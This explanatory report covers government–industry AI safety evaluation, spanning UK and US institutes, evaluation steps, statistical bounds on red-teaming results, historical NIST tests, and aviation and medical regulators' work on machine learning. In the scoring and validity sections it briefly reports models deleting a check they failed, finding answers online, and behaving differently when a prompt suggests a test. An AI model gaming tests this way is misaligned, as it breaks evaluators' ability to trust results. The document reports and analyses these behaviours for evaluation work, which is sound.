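# Government–industry partnerships for AI safety evaluation

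## What a joint AI safety evaluation is and how its work can be divided

In a joint AI safety evaluation, a public body and the company that built an AI system test it together. The system is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. The concern is usually severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyber attack, or operators losing control of the system. Governments began setting up specialist teams for this work in 2023. At that time, companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that outsiders could not verify the results.

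The developer has the model, the computers that run it and the engineers who know how to get good work out of it. The government lacks these but knows more about who might misuse the model and how, and much of that knowledge is secret. The department argued that, because of this knowledge, only governments can test for national-security risks. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announces agreements with the American and British testing bodies, makes the same argument from the company's side.

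Evaluations called "joint" vary in how much the company does, so a reader needs to know who did which part of the work. A company may just lend a model and read the report afterwards. The agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 went further. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* lists access to major new models before and after release, joint research on methods, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. Microsoft's US agreement goes further still and includes shared frameworks, datasets and workflows.

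### Terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its makers can stop it from doing. The evaluator sets tasks, observes how the system responds, and reaches a judgement. A *benchmark* is a type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that different systems can be compared, just as a county can compare its schools by giving every class the same spelling test.

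A *test harness* is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records its actions and scores them. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or a larger computing budget. Without enough elicitation, a test can underestimate what the model can do.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. Testers can ask how much harmful help a model could give without its safeguards, and separately how hard the safeguards are to bypass. *Red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or to find weaknesses in its safeguards, addresses the second question.

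In a *held-out test*, the testers keep the questions or the answers from the developer so that nobody can tune a system to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently runs such a test. NIST's *FAQs* on its AI Technology Evaluation describe a voluntary programme in which the agency tests models on blind data in a closed environment and supplies the data, metrics and scoring.

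The term "evaluation" has no settled meaning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, uses it for a single set of tasks. The guide acknowledges that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity, which is the sense used here. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public in August 2026 how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

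### Regulators and evaluation institutes

A regulator has legal power over products or firms. A medicines agency can demand a company's trial data and keep a drug off the market, and the EU AI Office has legal powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models. A government evaluation institute also tests models, but it cannot compel access or block a release, so it relies on developers' consent. Much writing on AI policy conflates the two, perhaps because both are part of the state and both produce findings about safety.

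The most important institutes in this field are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and its American counterpart. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists a lack of regulatory powers among the traits that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared.

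The British government's 2023 founding paper for UK AISI stated that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. UK AISI repeated the point a year later in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, where it denied that its tests were "government safety certificates". A company that has been through such a test has therefore not obtained a licence.

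Developers can also stop consenting to tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI's way of working, which depends on developers' goodwill, has been under threat. In October 2026 the British AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review, according to The Indian Express in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A regulator could at least have made a legal demand of firms that sell in its market. Even the prime minister, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluation without ordering them to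 accept it.

Still, voluntary cooperation has achieved a lot. By May 2026 all the major American frontier developers had agreed to voluntary tests before release, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although CAISI lacked permanent legal standing. Some of what testers need is also hard to obtain by law. A statute can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is less clear that it can make an engineer volunteer that the model does much better with a different set of tools.

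### The ten steps of an evaluation

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which draws on CAISI's experience with American developers, divides the work into three stages: setting objectives, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Dividing it further into ten steps makes it easier to see where one side can take over from the other. Most of the detail below comes from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing.

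The first step, which UK AISI calls risk modelling, is to choose a harm and work out how an AI system's measurable abilities could lead to it. For example, the team might ask how the ability to write certain kinds of code could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. Working this out in detail often depends on highly sensitive information about the people who might cause the harm.

The next step is to choose tasks that stand in for the harm, because directly testing whether a model can cause mass harm would itself be dangerous. Testers use questions with a marking guide, hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden "flag" on a target computer, and open-ended sessions with a specialist. They also run trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only internet search. If the feared attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's. The tasks should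 also cover a range of areas. UK AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

The third step is to set the pass mark. UK AISI aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and it gathers baselines from people or other models to compare scores against. It also writes the method and a draft report before the model arrives. Scientists call this preregistration, and it also makes the mark harder to change later. Who should set the mark is a political question. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* raises the concern that companies may face a patchwork of overlapping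 tests if every government sets its own mark.

Building the harness is mostly software work, and one team can do it for many users. UK AISI wrote and published a framework called Inspect. The fifth step is supplying the model, for which the institute depends on the company. UK AISI asked developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, as well as the version meant for the public. It also asked for a way to switch filters on and off, access to train the model further, regular talks with engineers, and enough time. American developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

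During elicitation, testers try out prompts, settings and tools. They should do this on different items from the ones they report results on, because a team that tunes and reports on the same items will tend to overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

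Software can score a multiple-choice answer or a captured flag. For longer answers, evaluators often have a second language model do the marking with a rubric from experts, and check a sample of its marks against human ones. People also need to read the test records, because models sometimes find the answers online or delete a check they failed.

Interpretation means relating the score back to the route to harm. UK AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It planned three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier leading to the next. The first tier is automated tests that take a few days, the second is hand-tuned work that takes one to two weeks, and the third is full expert red teaming or human trials over several weeks.

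The partners often publish only part of their results, since the results can help an attacker. The last step is to act on the results. The developer may strengthen a filter or delay a release, and the government may warn the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

The table shows who can take each step. The possible gains and risks follow from what each side knows and wants, but evidence is needed to establish how often they occur.

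| Step | Who can do it | If the public body does it | If the developer does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Either | Can use secret threat information; may follow the politics of the day | Sees what users already attempt; may pass over harms that embarrass the product |
| Write the tasks | Either | Can keep the questions held out; may misjudge what models find hard | Knows which tasks are too easy; may tune the model to them, even by accident |
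| Set the pass mark | Either | Answers to the public for the risk; may lack the data to place the mark well | Can tie the mark to its own safety plans; has a commercial reason to be lenient |
| Build the harness | Either | Can run one harness on every company's model; may handicap a model that it knows poorly | Can fit the tools to its model; makes comparison with rivals harder |
| Supply the model | Developer; either, once the weights are public | Needs no permission for public weights; sees them only after release | Learns of faults early; risks leaks of trade secrets |
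| Elicit | Either | Can imitate a determined outsider; may fall short for lack of time or know-how | Knows the best settings; gains little from an alarming result |
| Score | Either | Has no sales at stake; must find and pay expert markers | Can score fast and at scale; marks its own work |
| Interpret | Either | Can relate scores to real attackers; may be unable to show its reasons | Can explain odd behaviour; may explain it away |
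| Publish | Either, within the terms of the agreement | Gains public trust; may lose future access or inform attackers | Gains credit for openness; can select the flattering results |
| Act on the result | Both, with different powers | Can prepare defences; cannot stop a release unless it is a regulator | Can fix, delay or withdraw the model; bears the cost |

### Five criteria of quality

Judging whether cooperation improves an evaluation requires criteria for what makes an evaluation better. Five criteria are enough for the cases in this field, though they can conflict.

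The first requirement of a safety evaluation is validity, meaning that the test measures the harm in question. A test has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to capture, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. For example, a model that answers textbook questions on virology may or may not be useful to someone working in a laboratory. Automation adds pressure to test whatever a machine can mark. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which makes its results a weaker guide to ordinary use.

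The second criterion is elicitation. If the model did not cheat or see the answers beforehand, a high score shows that it has the ability being tested, but a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it. A reader should therefore look for the settings, tools, computing budget and state of the safeguards during the test before treating a low score as reassuring.

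Precision, the third, concerns how far luck could have produced the result. Suppose that red-teamers make 10 attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that. Call it *p*. The chance that 10 attempts in a row fail is (1 − *p*)^10. The exact method, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, rules out any value of *p* that would make so extreme a result less than 2.5% likely. The upper bound is the value at which the chance equals 2.5%:

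(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

Even if all ten attempts fail, the safeguard could thus still give way almost one time in three. The calculation uses 2.5% rather than 5% because a 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends. The same reasoning applies when every run succeeds. If a model completes a simulated attack in 12 runs out of 12, the lower bound on its success rate solves *p*^12 = 0.025, which gives 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%.

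The upper bound falls slowly as attempts are added. It takes 72 straight failures to bring it below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. The choice of formula matters less than the number of attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the exact interval as often conservative, meaning wider than necessary. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), two alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, best balanced width and reliability on pass-or-fail data. For ten failures in ten attempts, the Wilson upper bound is 28%.

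All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and that conditions do not change. Ten rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to ten, since whatever defeats the first will probably defeat the others. If the developer updates a filter after the fifth attempt, the ten results no longer describe a single system. The bounds also apply only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. Twelve successes on one simulated network show how reliably the model beats that network, but not how reliably it would beat others. A low success rate per attempt does not protect against a persistent attacker. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 300 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

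The fourth criterion is independence, which UK AISI takes to include the freedom to choose which risks to test and the absence of conflicts of interest. If the developer's servers log the test questions, the test is no longer held out, so UK AISI has sought guarantees against logging. The relationship with the developer can also threaten independence. Conversations with engineers improve elicitation but bring testers closer to the company, and an institute that needs access to future models has a reason to soften its criticism of current ones. Governments also have their own interests, such as the success of their national industry.

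The fifth criterion is effect on decisions, meaning that somebody does something different because of the evaluation. A company might repair a safeguard or postpone a launch, or a public agency might fix a weakness before attackers find it. This effect is difficult to establish from outside, since the company may have planned the repair anyway and often only the company knows whether it had. The hard case is when the institute judges a risk to be too high and the company does not, because voluntary cooperation does not then guarantee that anyone will act, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out.

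## Government-run tests of speech, search and face recognition before 2023

NIST was testing other organisations' software on held-out data decades before governments set up AI safety institutes. With the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, it developed a method researchers call a shared task or common task. An agency defines a problem and collects data for it, but withholds the answers and, in the strictest version, the questions too. Companies and universities submit any system they choose, and the agency scores them all by the same rule and publishes the results side by side.

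After an AI boom had ended in disappointment, American funding restarted in the mid-1980s. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit this to Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who put evaluation first. They think no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time. A funder with its own test does not have to trust a demonstration, and such testing began as a guard against fraud, according to the abstract of a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of AAAS, an American science association.

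### Speech recognition

The first DARPA speech test, in March 1987, was much less independent of the contractors than this routine suggests. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) lists the contractors under test as Carnegie Mellon University and the firm BBN. BBN had also written the 2,200 sentences from which all the test material came. Texas Instruments recorded people reading them, and the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, chose which recordings to use.

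The contractors influenced the choice of test material. The original plan provided 1,200 recordings for each of two kinds of system, but the organisers and contractors agreed on 100, partly because processing was slow. In live sessions, where visitors read sentences aloud to the machines, a system processed only three to five of 30 sentences in half an hour. BBN wanted test speakers who had finished recording their training material, and Carnegie Mellon preferred short sentences for the live sessions. Each contractor could also score itself with its own software before sending its data to the bureau.

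The rules barred contractors from tuning their systems by repeatedly running the test recordings, but allowed them to reuse the recordings to compare methods. Pallett conceded that so much reuse amounted to training on the test and would limit the recordings' future value. A grammar tells a recogniser what sequences of words to expect, and some contractors had also fitted theirs to the full list of sentences, including those in the test. Evaluators of language models now worry about the same problem when test questions appear in training data.

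The usual score in these tests was the word error rate. If a speaker says *N* words and the system substitutes *S* of them, deletes *D* and inserts *I* extra ones, then

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

A system that gets five words wrong, drops three and adds two in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 10%. In the early 1990s the best systems had an error rate of about 15% on dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*. The department's own system had an error rate of 7% in the 1994 test, which had no vocabulary limit. By 1998 the task was transcribing broadcast news, and *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gave the lowest error rate as 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before.

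Between 1994 and 1998 the organisers made the speech recognition task harder by using news broadcasts, which contain music, telephone interviews and unscripted talk. Speech recognition itself had not become worse. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a series from 2002 to 2009 that made the task harder again, moving on to meetings and to working out who spoke when. Changing the task keeps a test useful as systems improve, but results can't be compared across the change unless somebody also repeats the old test.

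### The Text Retrieval Conference

In the early 1990s, search-engine researchers had no large shared collection of documents to test on. Wayne asked Donna Harman, a search researcher at NIST, to help build one for a DARPA programme. She suggested releasing it to the public and holding a workshop to compare methods. That workshop, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), first met in 1992 and used about 750,000 documents. The largest collection in common use before then had about 12,000, according to Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*.

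A TREC test collection consists of documents, a set of search topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Two basic measures of a search system are

precision = relevant documents retrieved / all documents retrieved

recall = relevant documents retrieved / all relevant documents in the collection

Recall is the difficult one to measure because its denominator is the total number of relevant documents, including those that no system found. Counting them all would mean reading 750,000 documents for each topic, which is impractical.

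TREC uses *pooling* to limit how many documents assessors must judge. For each topic, the organisers merge the top results from each of many entrants' systems into one pool and remove the duplicates. Assessors judge only the documents in the pool, and the organisers count all others as irrelevant. For a collection that TREC built in 2005, 50 sets of results each contributed their top 55 documents, so assessors had at most 2,750 of the 1,033,461 documents to judge per topic, or less than 0.3%. The method assumes that systems built in different ways will together find enough of the relevant documents.

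*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) used the 2005 collection to show that this assumption weakens as collections grow. Most systems rank documents that contain the words of the topic's title first. In a small collection these soon run out and the pool reaches other relevant documents, but in a large one they fill the pool. For the topic "hospital fires", assessors might never see a report of a blaze on a maternity ward, and a system that found it would get no credit.

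The evidence came from an unusual entry by the company Sabir Research, which had built its queries from 250 terms that were common in relevant documents from an older collection, so the queries depended less on title words. The entry's overall score was only slightly above the median, yet about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant documents that no other entrant had contributed. Buckley and his co-authors rescored the entry as though it had never contributed to the pools. Its mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, fell by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. In several earlier English-language collections, the average change in such a test had been about 2% or less.

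The 2005 collection could thus be unfair to a newcomer with a new method, even though the assessors were impartial and the scoring rule was the same for everyone, because the entrants' results had determined which answers the assessors saw. Paying for deeper pools would help, but Buckley and colleagues point out that budgets do not allow pools to grow in step with the number of documents.

#### What TREC was worth

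RTI International, a research institute, carried out the 2010 economic study under contract to NIST, so NIST was paying for a valuation of its own programme. Rowe and colleagues compared what happened from 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history in which no public agency supported TREC. They asked researchers how much they valued TREC's resources, a method called contingent valuation, and weighed the answers against the costs of running and using the programme. Of the 404 respondents, 93 worked in the United States, including 28 at companies that together accounted for 58% of American corporate spending on search research in 2008.

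After discounting at 7% a year, the study estimated benefits of $53.3 million and costs of $15.9 million, a return of $3.35 per dollar. Extrapolating to organisations outside the survey raised the benefits to $80.7 million and the return to $5.07. Both ratios count only benefits to search researchers and their organisations, so savings to the public would be additional.

The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on respondents imagining the field without TREC, which nobody has observed. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used TREC's test collections, so the people estimating the loss had organised their work around it. There was no obvious comparison group, since TREC gave its data and findings to everyone. Over the same years, computers became cheaper, the web grew enormously, and search companies spent heavily on their own research. A survey cannot show whether respondents excluded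 the effects of these changes from their estimates.

The study's estimate for web search shows how hard it is to attribute improvements to TREC. Respondents believed that finding things on the web took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and on average they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist and an admirer of TREC, told the same research team that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s onward (most of the period in question), because its collections had not kept up with the data that search companies used.

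The evidence that search itself improved is firmer. Rowe and his co-authors cite a 1997 analysis that ran successive years' systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had become significantly better. One system, SMART, had improved by 20% to 25% a year on one of the main tasks. Easier tests can't explain these gains, because the collection stayed the same, but the analysis doesn't show how much the systems would have improved without TREC. I am more confident that TREC's economic benefits exceeded its costs than I am in the size of the gain, because even on the lower estimate, the programme would have lost money only if respondents had overstated its value more than threefold.

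### Face recognition vendor tests

In the speech tests and TREC, entrants ran their own systems and sent in the output. For face recognition, NIST ran the systems itself. Vendors submit compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code or how the method works. The software must fit an interface that NIST specifies. NIST loads a gallery of photographs that the vendors never see, searches it using other unseen photographs of the same people, and counts how often the software fails to return the right person.

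NIST (2018) reported that 5% of searches failed in the 2010 round, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The steep fall could have come from easier photographs, so NIST also repeated the 2014 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report that the best algorithm from 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, compared with 0.23% for the best from June 2018. The comparison is convincing because NIST had kept the photographs secret between the tests.

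Grother and his co-authors attribute this progress to vendors replacing older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which were transforming image recognition generally, so the test did not necessarily cause it.

The headline figure also applies to one kind of use, in which an investigator looks through a list of candidates. A licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day cannot review a list for each one, so it needs software that raises few false alarms. When NIST allowed a false alarm in only one search in a thousand, with a gallery of 12 million people, three of the leading algorithms missed between 10% and 16% of matches. The algorithms tested on twins almost always mistook one identical twin for the other. The 127 algorithms in the 2018 round were prototypes, so a good score did not guarantee that the product on sale would perform as well.

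| | Speech test, March 1987 | TREC | Face recognition, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the test | BBN wrote the sentences, Texas Instruments recorded them, the standards bureau selected them | NIST, at first with DARPA funding | NIST |
| What entrants received | The test recordings | The documents and topics | The specification of the interface |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Entrants | NIST |
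| Who scored the results | Entrants, followed by analysis at the bureau | Assessors, using pooled results | NIST |

The face recognition arrangement protects a held-out test best, but it is hard to use for frontier models. NIST could run a vendor's software on ordinary server processors. A frontier model needs far more hardware, and its developer has strong reasons not to hand over a copy. Testers therefore often have to send their questions to the developer's servers.

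### Entrants who wanted high scores

Entrants in all three programmes tried hard to do well. Cambridge's engineers still advertise that their 1994 system beat 14 others, including those from IBM and AT&T. IBM wrote, in a passage that NIST quotes, that taking part in TREC had helped improve its products. After NIST published results from a telephone speech test in April 2000, BBN and AT&T both submitted debugged runs within a week, according to the release history in NIST (2000). In the 2018 face recognition test, entrants received technical feedback after a first phase in February, and by June some had cut their misses by up to a factor of five.

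NIST had little need to elicit the systems' full ability itself, because the entrants chose the settings, found the bugs and decided which version to submit, and their own ranking suffered if they did any of this badly.

Tests for dangerous capabilities cannot rely on developers wanting the highest possible score. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions about making a pathogen, and another two weeks of work on prompts and tools would raise that to 70%. A face recognition vendor that could improve its score this much would do the extra work. For an AI developer, the higher score could mean a later launch, costlier safeguards and closer attention from government. The developer could get a reassuring result without cheating, just by stopping early, and the public would bear much of the harm from the error.

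The incentive is worse in some fields than in others. Skill at finding software flaws is dangerous when attackers have it, but defenders will pay for it, so a developer may be happy to demonstrate it. To design safeguards, a careful company also needs to know what its model can do, and it would be embarrassed if outsiders later got the model to do much more. These seem to me real reasons to elicit a model's abilities properly, though probably weaker ones for biology than for cyber security. A tester who sees only the final score cannot tell how much these reasons influenced the developer.

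Publishing a ranking would not fix this. Named, ranked results pushed face recognition vendors to improve, but in a test of how dangerous a model is, developers look best when they score lowest, which they can do by making less effort. Attackers could also use the ranking to choose a model.

The problem is different in safeguard tests, where the developer does want a good result. A good result means that the attacks failed, so the developer gains nothing from helping the attackers. In both cases, a public body that uses secret test data and a common scoring rule, as NIST did, still has to supply the effort that used to come from competition.

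## Tests developed by aviation, medical and financial regulators with firms, 2019 to 2026

In aviation and medicine, a company has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe before selling it. A company that tests too little lacks the evidence to do this, so these regulators have less need than NIST's successors to do the missing testing themselves. However, their rules on evidence were written for products whose behaviour engineers had specified, and nobody had settled what evidence would suffice for machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data. From 2019, several regulators worked on this problem with firms they supervise, usually using the firms' own products. Financial regulators ran similar projects, although they mostly supervise firms and do not approve each piece of software.

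### Neural networks in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets common safety rules for civil aviation. Under the usual guidance for aircraft software, engineers state what a program must do and show that each part of the code serves one of those requirements. But training sets a neural network's numerical weights automatically, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

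In July 2019 EASA started a ten-month project on design assurance for neural networks with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that builds autonomous flight software. The project used a system that guides an aircraft to a runway from camera images. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a Daedalean product that looks for other aircraft. Daedalean supplied the systems and the machine-learning engineers, and EASA supplied its knowledge of certification. The public version of the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), lists six authors from EASA and seven from Daedalean.

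#### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from the requirements to the code, and then up the other side, checking each level against its requirements. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the part that learns, which makes a W. After setting the requirements for the whole system in the usual way, the developer goes through seven steps:

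1. *Data management.* Collect, label and process separate sets of data for training the network, for choosing between versions of it, and for the final test.
2. *Learning process management.* Decide which types of network to try, how to measure their errors and how to pick the best version.
3. *Model training.* Train and compare versions until one comes out best.
4. *Learning process verification.* Run that one model on the final test data, and study how it fails as well as how often.
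5. *Model implementation.* Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the computer that trained it.
6. *Inference model verification.* Check that the converted model is fast enough, fits in memory and still performs as required.
7. *Independent data and learning verification.* Go back over the whole process to check that the developer used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

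The developer then checks the complete system against its original requirements, as for any other aircraft equipment.

The fifth and sixth steps are included because engineers often shrink a network to make it run in real time, by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them. Results from the original network may not hold for the smaller one. In the fourth step, Cima and colleagues allow developers to try several models on the final test data only under careful control, because repeated use invalidates the guarantee the test is supposed to provide. Pallett knew a similar restriction from the speech tests of 1987.

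#### Requirements on the data

The traffic-detection system's camera takes 12-megapixel pictures. Ordinary software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and the network draws a box around anything in a tile that it classifies as an aircraft. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive pictures into a track.

The requirements state that the system must work from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, in weather clear enough for visual flying, and at least 300 feet above the ground. The data must cover these conditions in the proportions that real flights will meet. Pictures taken only at noon under a blue sky would be a poor basis for a system that must also work on hazy afternoons.

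Checking that the data meet this requirement is hard because a colour tile consists of 786,432 numbers, too many to compare the full range of training pictures directly with the full range of pictures from real flights. Cima and colleagues propose comparing summaries of the pictures instead, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. A mismatch shows that the two sets of pictures differ, but a match is weaker evidence that they are alike, because they may differ in some way that nobody measured. The system therefore also needs a monitor that checks for unfamiliar pictures during flight.

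#### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model will do on new data than it did in development. The joint report uses a bound of this form:

average error in operation < average error in development + *ε*

The margin *ε* allows for pictures that the model has never seen, and it shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. For one fixed model and *n* independent test pictures, each marked right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

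*ε* = √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* )

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 pictures and *δ* at 5%, *ε* is about 0.012. If the model makes errors on 2% of the test pictures, its true error rate is therefore below about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. Getting *ε* down to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million independent pictures, and successive frames from one flight are not independent.

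The bound applies only if the test pictures are a representative sample of those the system will process in use. If they include no snow-covered ground, the bound does not apply to flights over snow.

The bound also limits only the average error rate. Suppose that the 2% error rate is all missed aircraft, and that the sun is low in 5% of the pictures. If the network misses the aircraft in 30% of those pictures, they account for 1.5 percentage points of the total, and the error rate in the rest is about 0.5%. The bound still holds, but the network is unreliable for a pilot flying towards the sun. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring averages separately for different parts of the operating conditions to find weaknesses like this one.

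The average is also a poor predictor of consecutive errors. Whatever hides an aircraft in one picture may well hide it in the next, which would make five misses in a row almost as likely as one. If misses at a rate of 2% were independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in five given pictures in a row would be about three in a billion. Tracking software can correct isolated errors much more easily than persistent ones. The joint report mentions traffic cones that a network consistently detected as helicopters, an error that averaging over more pictures of the same cones would not remove.

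For these reasons, a bound on the network alone cannot establish that an aircraft is safe. The bound is one input to an analysis that also has to cover the tracker, the monitor and the pilot.

#### The safety analysis and its missing parts

For part of that larger analysis, the partners listed ways the system could fail and ranked the consequences. If the system stops working without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, they ranked the failure as "hazardous" when the system only advises a pilot, and as "catastrophic", the worst category, when it steers an autonomous aircraft. If the system warns the pilot that it has stopped, they ranked the failure as "minor".

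The lower ranking for piloted aircraft depends on the assumption that the crew will stay as alert as they would without the system. This may not hold, because people tend to watch less carefully when a machine watches for them. The project did not cover how to verify each kind of failure.

For confidentiality reasons, the public report also leaves out the sections on how individual faults combine, how the neural network fits into the whole system, and how strict the development process should be for each component. An outside engineer can follow the method but cannot check whether it makes the risk of collision low enough for this product.

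#### What EASA changed

The two projects clearly influenced EASA's own documents. In April 2021 the agency opened a consultation on its first guidance for machine learning that assists a human, and it used the landing system as a worked example. It published the final version that December. According to Avionics News (2023), the guidance requires developers to comply with the W-shaped process. However, EASA intended the guidance as preparation for formal requirements, which it still had to write.

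Most of the evidence about performance in flight comes from a later American project. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored a year of research in which Daedalean analysed flight tests of its landing system and applied the W-shaped process to it. In an AVweb account, the company reported that the system had spotted a runway outside its training data from almost 5 km away. This is encouraging, but one runway is far too few to estimate a failure rate, and Daedalean wrote up the results itself.

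EASA then paid for research on the parts of its framework that were still vague. Its project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) brought in a wider group of researchers to look for ways to measure whether data are complete and whether a model generalises and is robust. According to project slides published by EASA, there was a lack of tools for checking that data are complete and representative. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, still found only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into specific requirements for a network. Seven years after the first project began, EASA's framework was clearer about which claims a developer has to support than about how to support them.

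### Medical devices

#### The AI Airlock

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* explains that the existing framework was meant for traditional medical technologies. A hip implant stays the same after surgery, but a company can update an AI product every month, and a product built on a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

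The AI Airlock is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator and companies try out products under supervision to see where the rules fall short. The agency chose five technologies for a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and the pilot's final report covers four case studies. To qualify, a product had to have potential benefits for patients and the National Health Service (NHS), be new in some way, and raise a regulatory problem that was ready for testing. Seven more technologies, including software that writes a doctor's clinical notes, took part in Phase 2 from April 2025 to March 2026. The participating companies included Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath.

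The MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes the Airlock's simulation tests as roundtable workshops where specialists talked through set questions, so the word "simulation" can mislead. One workshop, held online in February 2025, dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* lists the agency, the NHS and NICE (which recommends treatments to the NHS) among the participants. A workshop of this kind can reveal that a hospital and a manufacturer disagree about what counts as a serious error, but it cannot measure how often a product makes one.

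According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on how to test them, but the participating firms carried out all the virtual and real-world tests, did all the analysis and wrote their own case studies. Pilot participants paid no fee but had to fund their own studies, including access to data, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

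The agency therefore worked with companies mainly on the early steps of the ten-step evaluation, choosing the harm and designing the test, and later combined the findings across companies. The published results on each product are the company's own account. An outside evaluator reviewed how well each phase of the Airlock ran, which is different from repeating the product tests.

One finding was that products without firm limits begin to go beyond their intended purpose. A note-taking tool, for example, might start to suggest a diagnosis. This matters legally as well as medically, because a product's intended purpose determines which rules apply to it. A company that tested only the quality of the notes could miss the problem.

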